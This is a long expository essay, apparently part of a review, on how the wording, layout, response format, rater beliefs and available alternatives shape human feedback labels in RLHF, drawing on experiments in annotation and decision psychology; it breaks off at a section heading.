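Someone training a puppy will praise a clumsy sit that they would ignore from an older dog. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people treat an artificial learner the same way. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

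After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. In the first two of three training rounds, the dog behaved in line with its history. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all three groups judged an identical first step.

| Stated history | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
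|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, participants mildly rewarded the step when the dog had been bad and punished it otherwise. The bad group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 in both cases), but the alright and good groups did not differ reliably from each other. Individual responses varied a lot, with standard deviations between 20 and 25 points. Participants learned the dog's history both from the description and from watching two rounds, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the description.

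MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. In a given situation, the advantage of an action a is

Advantage(a) = Q(a) − V.

Q(a) is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action a now and then acts as usual. V is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the learner's normal performance.

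Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. A poor learner nearly always takes the worst action, so its expected value V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about 5 − 0 = +5. A good learner nearly always takes the best action, so V is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of about 5 − 10 = −5. For a learner that picks among the three at random, V is 5 and the middle action has an advantage of 0, so it earns neither praise nor criticism. The action is equally good in every case, but a teacher who wants improvement has a sound reason to praise it early and discourage it later.

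The dog experiment fits this account only in part. If a dog always takes the alright route, an alright step is its normal performance and has an advantage of zero. A good dog that takes the same step has got worse and should receive the harshest feedback. But participants punished the alright dog at least as much as the good one, perhaps because they were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving. The data show that feedback depends on the learner's history, but not that the advantage function describes this dependence. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, nevertheless treats the matter as fairly settled, describing such feedback as mathematically distinct from a reward and better represented as an advantage.

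The distinction matters when a developer pools ratings from different stages of training. Suppose most ratings of the middle action come from early in training, when raters gave it +5. Most ratings of the best action come from later, when the learner took it nearly every time and raters gave it 10 − 10 = 0. A model that treats these numbers as fixed rewards will rank the middle action above the best one, even though no rater thought it was better.

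MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a real robot using TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so the algorithm lowered its estimate of how good staying was. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any praise strengthens the behaviour. It learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed.

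Most RLHF uses comparisons, which partly cancel the problem. If a rater compares the middle action with the best one, the actions' advantages are +5 and +10 for the poor learner, and −5 and 0 for the good learner. The gap is 5 in both cases because V is subtracted from both actions' values, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers generally regard comparisons as more stable than absolute ratings, and this may be one reason why. The problem remains with a thumbs-up button, which a user may well press because an answer was better than they had come to expect from that chatbot.

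### What raters expect the system to do next

The cancellation works only if the actions' values stay the same, and they may not. Q(a) is the value of an action if the learner then behaves as usual, so an action that leads somewhere dangerous is worth more to a skilled learner than to a clumsy one.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with two routes to its destination. One runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from it. A rater watches the car complete part of each route safely and says which is better. The cliff road is faster, and it is the right choice for a car that can repeat the manoeuvre precisely and drive perfectly afterwards. But if training produces a car that drives slightly worse than the one in the clip, a preference for the cliff road could lead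 that car to drive off the cliff.

They also reduce the problem to a few steps. A safe action yields 0. A risky action leads to a second choice, where one option yields +10 and the other −10. If the system picks the better option with probability p, the risky action has an expected payoff of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. A rater who expects a 90% success rate values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. A rater who expects 30% values it at −4 and prefers the safe action. Both raters see the same two clips, which end before the second choice, and both reason correctly from their expectations.

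The usual preference models have no place for this disagreement. In one of them, the rater adds up the rewards visible in each clip. Another compares each action in the clip with the best possible play, and assumes that best possible play will follow. Dandekar and colleagues suggest a third, in which raters judge each action by its advantage for the system as they imagine it:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(α × (total advantage in clip 1 − total advantage in clip 2)),

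where later steps count for less and α sets how consistently raters choose the clip with the higher total.

What should a rater imagine, then? Raters who assume perfect play favour actions that the system can't carry through. Raters who assume incompetence miss good opportunities. The ideal belief, according to Dandekar and colleagues, is whichever one produces labels that lead to the best policy training can actually reach from those clips. No rater could be expected to know this, since it depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of data. They do prove a limit on the harm from getting it wrong. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, then

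value of the trained policy ≥ value of the best reachable policy − δ / (1 − γ).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. The bound gets looser as γ increases, so an error of 2 can reduce the total discounted reward by at most 20 when γ is 0.9, and by at most 200 when γ is 0.99. The bound also rests on strong assumptions: each clip is a single step, raters make no mistakes, and the policy follows every preference exactly. In simulations, beliefs close to the ideal usually gave the best results, and assuming perfect play was often a mistake.

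Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about a system change their labels. Before asking for preferences about driving, they showed participants a video of either safe or unsafe driving, with 46 people in each group. The groups' preferences differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group is 31 percentage points more likely to score above the other person than below. This is a modest effect from one fairly small study. The video of unsafe driving might also have made accidents in general easier to imagine, which would push people towards caution whatever they thought of the car.

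Under the definition of framing effects used for human feedback, an honest video of the system's driving would be new information rather than framing, because the system's skill is relevant to which route it should take. An unrepresentative video would be misinformation. In either case the label changes while the two clips stay the same, so the usual equation fails even if wording does not affect any rater.

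This problem mostly affects agents that carry out long tasks. When a chatbot answers a single question, only the user's reaction follows its answer. But whether an agent should delete the old files before copying the new ones depends on how likely it is to make a mistake while copying, and a rater who sees only the first ten steps has to guess how likely that is.

### Labels meant as lessons

A rater may also respond to what the label will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

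Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half labelled as coming from another person and half as coming from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The group that thought it was training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but both groups treated the fairer offers alike.

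Participants may have accepted fewer unfair offers because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. They too accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and they did not differ reliably from the 127 who expected to face the AI themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI also kept accepting fewer unfair offers in a later session, after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything.

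It is less clear why they did it. Little money was at stake, since participants in the 2023 experiments received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Only the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round, as a reminder, so some of the change might come from feeling watched. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool, one of the three researchers, says in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

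Whatever their motive, the participants chose differently when they knew they were training an AI. This is a problem for the idea that RLHF reveals preferences the way a shopper's purchases do. It may not matter for paid raters, since they always know that their labels train a system, and most developers would rather learn how a rater thinks an AI should behave than what the rater would privately tolerate. It matters more when a developer combines those labels with clicks from ordinary users, who may not know or care that the developer trains on them. The two sets of labels could then differ even if the people and the answers were the same.

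Feedback may also depend on what raters think the training will do. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn from their answers. Participants who thought it would copy human ideas of fairness had a reason to set a good example, while those who thought it would try to maximise its own winnings had a reason to punish stingy offers. Chatbot raters are in a similar position, and may exaggerate a mild objection because they expect one label among thousands to have little effect.

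### Errors that raters share

Developers can tolerate a lot of noise in feedback if the errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that errors in human feedback are not independent. (The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of the Boltzmann distribution.) In their view, feedback depends on who gives it, in what setting, and at what point in the interaction. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than the average user of a phone assistant would, and the same person's energy and motivation change over a session. The paper is a position paper that poses eighteen research questions and reports no experiment, but the claim that raters differ and get tired needs little experimental support.

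Influences that all raters share are a more serious problem than differences between individuals, which average out over a large pool of raters. Casper and colleagues give the example of raters asked to select text that meets certain constraints. This task can push every rater toward evasive or empty answers, since those break no rules.

A calculation shows how much shared influence matters. Imagine that a developer could choose among many reasonable wordings of a question. Across these wordings, the share of raters who pick answer A averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer picks one wording and collects 10,000 labels for this pair of answers. If the labels were independent, the standard error would be half a percentage point. But they all share one wording, which gives any two of them a correlation of

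ρ = 0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01.

The number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the average is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 99.

The developer has paid for 10,000 labels that provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Another 10,000 would add the equivalent of less than one independent label. Collecting 100 labels under each of 100 wordings would provide far more information for the same money.

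This loss is also hard to detect from the labels. When all the raters see the same wording, they may agree closely, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality. Its influence on them shows up only when somebody changes the wording.

### Putting the missing inputs back

Feedback is still a function if its inputs include what the rater sees and the circumstances of the judgement, which Casper and colleagues add: y = f(v(π, x), H, c). A defender of RLHF could say that the usual equation was a simplification and that the longer one repairs it.

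Feedback can be described as a function if its inputs include the rater, the question on the screen and the rater's opinion of what the system can do, as well as the example. Almost any process is a function if it is given enough inputs. But the reward model has to score the policy's outputs during training, when those other inputs are absent, so it computes r(x), a score for the example alone. Because the labels it learned from depended on the other inputs too, somebody has to choose a context or average over several at some point between the labels and the score.

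A developer who collects every label under one wording and one layout has chosen a framing. Within that framing, the usual equation may hold quite well, and the reward model may predict new labels accurately. But it predicts judgements made under that framing, and a different framing could have produced a different reward model from the same raters and examples. Even this consistency is hard to maintain when feedback depends on raters' beliefs about the system. The policy changes during training, so beliefs that were correct in the first week may be wrong by the sixth.

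A reward model can take the recorded context c as a further input, r(x, c), but this postpones the choice of which context to use. During policy training, c still needs a value before the program can compute a score. If one of the inputs is "the rater believes the car is a skilled driver", someone must decide whether to train the policy as though that were true.

If nobody decides how to average the labels, the fitting procedure still averages them, possibly in a way the developer would not have picked. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others and is equivalent to a majority vote when there are only two options.

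A majority vote ignores how much is at stake in each context. Suppose 60% of the raters in the driving example think the car is skilled and prefer the cliff road because it saves a little time, which they value at 1. The other 40% think the car is clumsy and value avoiding the cliff at 10. If everyone picks the road they consider better, the cliff road gets 60% of the labels and the higher score. Averaging the values would favour the long road by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

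Deliberately averaging across framings also requires choosing weights, and the choice can change which option wins. In the disease problem, the sure option's share was 72% in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version. With equal weights, its average is 47%, so the gamble wins. With a weight of 60% on the "saved" version, its average rises to 52%, so the sure option wins.

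## How wording, layout, response format and alternatives change labels

The importance of framing depends on how much it changes labels, which few studies have measured in RLHF. In the 2023 review *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list habits that survey researchers know well, such as agreeing with whatever a question proposes, favouring the first or last option on a list, and repeating the same answer to finish sooner. They knew of no study that had measured these habits in RLHF. Many researchers at the time tested their methods on simulated raters, which don't get tired or misread questions.

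A few experiments use RLHF tasks, including one that changed only the question raters answered. Most of the evidence, however, comes from related labelling work, in which people mark tweets as hateful or photographs as breaking a dress code. These raters often come from the same online marketplaces as RLHF raters, but they usually judge one item at a time, which affects how to interpret the results. A layout that makes everyone stricter will clearly change single-item labels, but its effect would largely cancel out when raters compare two answers.

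### Layout and order

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested layout by asking 917 people in the United States to mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 English tweets. The raters, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, all read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five designs that differed only in how the questions were arranged. They collected three sets of labels for every tweet under each design, about 45,000 sets in all.

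| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

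So the same tweets received a quarter more hate-speech labels under one design than under another. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them think more about how the categories differ. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the boxes in reverse order.

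In the two designs where raters went through their tweets twice, they applied each category more often on the first pass than on the second. Kern and colleagues suspect that raters became tired or bored, but did not test this.

Totals can hide changes in which tweets raters flag, so the researchers also compared each tweet's majority label across designs using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the single-screen design and the other four, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 between designs. Some of this disagreement would have appeared even with the same layout, because three raters can easily split differently on a borderline tweet the second time. The study did not run any design twice, so it did not measure how much.

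Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design. They used BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to sort text, with 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tweets that raters flagged and tweets that they didn't. The classifiers scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% on hate speech when tested against labels from all five designs together. The classifier trained on single-screen labels did worst on offensive language, and its predictions differed most from the others'. On hate speech, the classifier trained on labels from the last design in the table needed more data than the rest to reach an acceptable score.

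Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage on test labels collected under the same layout as their training labels, though they should have had one if each layout taught a distinct standard. The way the researchers measured performance may partly explain this. If a layout only makes raters more willing to label tweets as hate speech, a classifier trained on their labels will catch more of the tweets labelled hate speech in the test set but also wrongly flag more of the others, so its balanced accuracy can stay the same. Their second measure depends only on how well a classifier ranks tweets from least to most hateful, so it would not detect a uniform change in strictness.

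This is mildly reassuring for a developer who collects comparisons, because a comparison depends on the ranking too. A developer who collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has more reason to worry, because layout can shift the point at which a rater switches from one button to the other.

The size of order effects also varies between similar experiments. Kern and colleagues describe a 2022 study by members of the same group in which raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share marked as offensive language hardly changed. In the two-screen designs of 2023, the hate-speech gap was in the same direction but was 1.4 percentage points instead of about seven. A developer could not use either figure to correct another dataset.

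Earlier items can also affect how raters label later ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that a run of highly subjective texts made the next ones seem more objective. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites experiments on similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. The hate speech study is a 2024 follow-up by Beck and colleagues, from the group behind *Annotation Sensitivity*. Each rater of the Estonian texts saw them in a different random order, so any such effect would add random noise to the ratings rather than bias them all in the same direction. Shuffling is less effective in RLHF because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the outputs come from a policy that changes during training. Raters in the last week therefore see a different range of neighbouring answers from raters in the first.

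### Labels filled in before the rater arrives

Some developers save money by having a model propose labels and paying people to check them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this practice by having 2,784 raters check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. On every screen, raters saw a figure "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors themselves and had expert answers for all ten tables.

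Half of the raters had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to click. The raters who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong figures through but also challenged fewer correct ones. The two changes roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the raters' characteristics. The paper's summary stresses the wrong figures that raters accepted rather than the drop in mistaken rejections. The lesson for RLHF is that raters choose an answer less often when it requires extra work, even when average accuracy doesn't reveal the change. A developer who requires a written reason for every "unsafe" label, but none for "safe", creates the same imbalance.

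Two other manipulations had no clear effect. Half of the raters saw three correct suggestions first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but both groups treated the remaining seven alike. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters didn't help either. Raters who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though this is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes. Raters caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

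Every rater saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed the labels. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch. They also warn that agreement between raters can exaggerate the quality of corrected labels, because every rater has seen the same suggestion.

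### Asking about a feature or about a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, report some of the largest shifts among the experiments on wording. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. One group of raters, recruited on Mechanical Turk, said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. The other group read the code and said whether the item broke it. For every code, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

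The researchers counted an item as a violation in the first group if a rater reported any of the three features. Raters who judged features produced more violations than the other group, although under the code the numbers should have been the same. The average gap was under eight percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Among meals on which raters already disagreed, 63% received significantly different verdicts from the two groups.

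The "any of three" rule could inflate the first group's violations, because one doubtful yes is enough to count as a violation. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because the second group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when giving reasons for their verdicts.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a yes amounts to an accusation. Suppose a rater is 60% sure that a dog counts as "large". If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rater should answer yes to "Is this dog large?". Now suppose that wrongly accusing the owner is twice as bad as missing a violation. Saying "violation" is worthwhile only if

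p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2,

which requires p, the probability that the dog is large, to exceed two-thirds. The same rater, with the same view of the same dog, should now answer no.

On this account, the shift is not a pure framing effect, because the second question includes information about consequences that the first leaves out. The researchers tried to narrow the gap by telling a third group the purpose of the features, such as that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces, but the difference from the rule group remained. However, the third group still did not see the rule, so they may not have felt they were accusing anybody.

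Balagopalan and colleagues also trained models on each set of labels and tested them on people's judgements of whether the rule had been broken. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data.

None of this research involved RLHF, but the rubrics that developers use to grade open-ended answers split up a judgement in the same way. Someone who checks "mentions a specific dose" and "omits a warning" one at a time might reject an answer that they would have accepted if asked whether it was unsafe. Balagopalan and colleagues tested people, so their results don't show whether AI judges have the same gap.

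The paper also reports that labels did not change significantly when the researchers asked a subsample of raters about "compliance" instead of "violation". This change in wording is the experiment's closest equivalent to the classic manipulation of "saved" and "die". It also did not matter whether raters gave their verdict before or after identifying the features.

### Small changes to the instructions

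*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested a wider range of rewordings. Raters scored how offensive a text was or identified the emotion in it. The researchers wrote ten versions of the instructions for each task. For each version, ten people judged each text, and each person saw only one version per task.

Several changes made no detectable difference, including capital letters for the labels and an extra "or" in the list of options. Adding definitions changed the offensiveness scores, but a definition of the task did not change the emotion labels. Adding "Be careful with your answer" changed the emotion labels but not the offensiveness scores. Reversing the order of the options changed the offensiveness scores, while shuffling them barely changed the emotion labels.

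These results need some caution because Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons with the original instructions, and about one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Three of the eight significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The test also treats the labels as independent, though each person contributed 20 of them, so a few unusually strict raters in one group could look like an effect of the instructions.

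Still, the human raters seem to have been steadier than language models on the same tasks. The models' answers barely changed under some rewordings and changed drastically under others. The human answers differed from the baseline by a similar amount whatever the change, as one would expect if most of the difference came from having only ten raters per text. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of an instruction without changing its meaning shifted a language model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings.

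An activity before labelling may affect raters more than a change in wording. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters who first completed an elicitation step, meant to make them draw on their lived experience, with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029), and their labels for the same item varied more. Ratings were also higher with elicitation among participants outside the study's lived-experience group (3.08 against 2.68). The sample is small, and the elicitation may have reminded people of relevant knowledge rather than biased them, in which case the higher ratings could be better.

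### Asking for the better answer or the worse one

The psychologist Eldar Shafir devised the experiment with the two holiday destinations and explained its result in *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993). He argued that people give more weight to merits when asked to choose, because they look for reasons to choose, and more weight to faults when asked to reject, because they look for reasons to reject.

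Another of Shafir's problems involved a custody dispute. One parent was average in every respect, while the other had notable strengths, such as a close relationship with the child, and notable weaknesses, such as frequent travel for work. When asked who should get custody, 64% of one group picked the second parent. When asked who should be denied it, 55% of another group picked the same parent. Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so the two figures should have added up to about 100%.

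The finding has replicated poorly. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and Compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two produced effects like the original ones, two produced opposite effects, and four produced none. Any argument about RLHF that relies on a general difference between choosing and rejecting is therefore weakly supported.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* suggests that always asking for the better answer may have affected reward models. Its evidence comes from tests of ten openly available models. Each was given the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token reply, where a token is a word or word fragment and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The models drew finer distinctions among high-scoring replies than among low-scoring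 ones. They also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the prompt asked for something bad.

The pattern fits the suspicion about labelling, but the tests examined finished reward models, not raters. The text used to pretrain the underlying language models, or the selection of answers that raters compared, could also produce this pattern. A developer could test the suspicion directly, at little expense, by asking half of the raters which answer is worse instead of which is better, and comparing the two resulting reward models.

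### Ratings, rankings and preference reversals

Psychologists have studied the effect of response format for more than fifty years, mostly with gambles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

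The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately. Many chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

A common explanation is that people attend most to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. A choice doesn't require an amount, so people give more weight to the chance of winning. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the reversals away, using real money and other precautions, but the reversals persisted.

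In RLHF, a score is the nearest equivalent of a price. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared scores with choices for answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same answers, which they could declare equal. The study then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the comparison. The two formats disagreed for 58% of 500 pairs, and for 59.4% of some 42,000 pairs when GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the raters.

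The 58% includes pairs in which both answers received the same score and a rater then preferred one, so it does not show that raters usually contradicted themselves. Such ties were probably common, because about 80% of the answers scored above 4 and human raters gave many of them a perfect 7. Raters also disagree within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority of three others, agreement was only 62.7%, even with half credit where one side had called the answers equal. Some of the 58% must therefore be disagreement that would have occurred without a change of format. To isolate the effect of format, one would want to know how often the same people change their answers when asked twice in the same format.

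Still, there are signs of a real difference between scoring answers singly and comparing them. In the disagreements that Bansal and colleagues read, raters gave higher scores to answers packed with information but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw two together. This may be partly because a second answer helps raters spot mistakes. A rater who sees only "take 400 mg" may have no reason to doubt it, but one who also sees "take 40 mg" knows that at least one of the answers is probably wrong. If so, comparison gives raters extra evidence as well as reframing the task.

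Bansal and colleagues also tested how the two formats affect trained systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. Human judges evaluated the picks against answers from a reference model. When the judges made comparisons, the system built on comparisons beat the original Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one built on scores beat it by 5.3. When the judges gave scores, the gains were 4 points for the comparison system and 5 for the score system. That one-point difference is too small to mean much, but the comparison system's advantage disappeared when the evaluation format changed. A developer who trains and evaluates with comparisons could easily conclude that comparisons are the better training data, even though much of the advantage comes from the evaluation format.

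The response format also includes the set of available labels. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, two of the clearest effects came from changing the number of grades on the offensiveness scale and from replacing the names of emotions with near-synonyms. What a rater calls "slightly offensive" depends on whether "somewhat offensive" is also an option. The available labels therefore affect how to interpret preference data from different companies. Bansal and colleagues let raters call two answers equal, but Anthropic's eight-point scale had no midpoint, so anything that swayed an undecided rater, including which answer was on the left, would enter the data as a preference.

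### When the other answers matter

The standard mathematics of preference learning assumes that the choice between two options does not depend on what else is available. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If S is the set of answers on the screen, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers is

P(A chosen from S) = exp(r(A)) / (sum of exp(r(k)) over every answer k in S).

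Dividing the probability for A by the probability for B cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't depend on S. Under this model, if raters choose A one and a half times as often as B when they see only those two, the ratio must stay the same when they see ten more options.

People do not always choose this way. In the attraction effect, adding a third option that is similar to one of the others but clearly worse draws choices towards the option it resembles. In an invented example with three answers to the question about a drug, answer A gives the dose plainly, answer B gives the dose and explains the risks, and answer C covers the same risks as B but rambles and gets one of them wrong.

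| Answers shown | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | |
| A, B and C | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Few raters choose C, but its presence makes B look better. The ratio of A to B falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Under independence, A and B would have split the remaining 95% in the original proportion, 57% to 38%. No pair of fixed scores can fit both rows of the table, and a developer would rank A or B first depending on whether C was on the screen. The rise in B's share from 40% to 50% is even harder to explain, because adding C could not have increased B's share if every rater had a fixed ranking of the three answers.

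Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982 with consumer products described by a few numbers, such as price and quality ratings. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that the effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number. The effect could well be weak in RLHF, because chatbot answers are prose and a rater may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect.

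Independence can also fail without any psychological quirk, and this failure is more worrying. Suppose that 60% of an image generator's users want a photograph of a harbour and 40% want a painting of one. Each user picks one picture from a screen that shows one painting and three nearly identical photographs. The photograph lovers divide their choices evenly, so each photograph gets 20% and the painting gets 40%. A model that assumes independence will then put the painting ahead of each photograph by

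ln(0.40 / 0.20) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

It will predict that 67% of users would prefer the painting to a single photograph, when only 40% would. Training on that score pushes the generator towards paintings, even though most of its users would prefer a photograph. Every user in this example had a stable preference and reported it honestly.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that RLHF algorithms can reward responses at odds with people's preferences because the algorithms assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They argue that this assumption also hinders new ways of collecting feedback. For example, when raters pick the best of many answers, which seems efficient, the result depends on how many near-copies of each answer the developer includes.

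Comparing two answers at a time avoids the vote splitting in the harbour example. The painting would lose to each photograph by 60 to 40, so its fitted score would be lower than theirs. Full rankings also avoid the problem if the developer breaks them into pairs, because a rater who prefers photographs would rank all three above the painting. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model whose raters ranked four to nine answers at once.

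Showing answers in pairs does not entirely remove the influence of alternatives, because people still compare each answer with another. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots, read the replies side by side and vote. They say this display makes differences in language and style more noticeable than a single conversation would. That is plausible, but they did not test it against a group that saw one reply at a time. If they are right, the qualities that decide a vote will depend on the pairing. Voters will choose between two equally accurate replies by tone, but they will reject a reply with an obvious error whatever its tone.

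Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B in 62% of comparisons and B beats C in 62%, each gap in score is about 0.5, so A should lead C by about 1 and beat it about 73% of the time. A rate far from 73% would mean that the scores depend on the pairings. Termignon and colleagues had collected more than 250,000 votes on conversations across 104 models by February 2026, and they use the Bradley–Terry model for the site's public ranking. A dataset of that size would allow this check, at least for whole models. The check is harder for single answers, because a reward model's training data may compare each answer with only one other, and would then contain no evidence of how it compares with the rest.

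## Whether there is a settled judgement for framing to distort

Calling a change in labels a distortion implies that the rater had a judgement the label should have recorded. Sometimes the rater clearly did. If the correct dose is 40 mg and a confident layout leads a pharmacist to approve "400 mg", the pharmacist would agree that the label is wrong. Whether such a judgement exists is much less clear when a rater chooses between an answer that gives the dose plainly and one that adds warnings. The rater may never have thought about how much caution a stranger needs, and may have no view until the two answers appear.

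### Finding a preference or forming one

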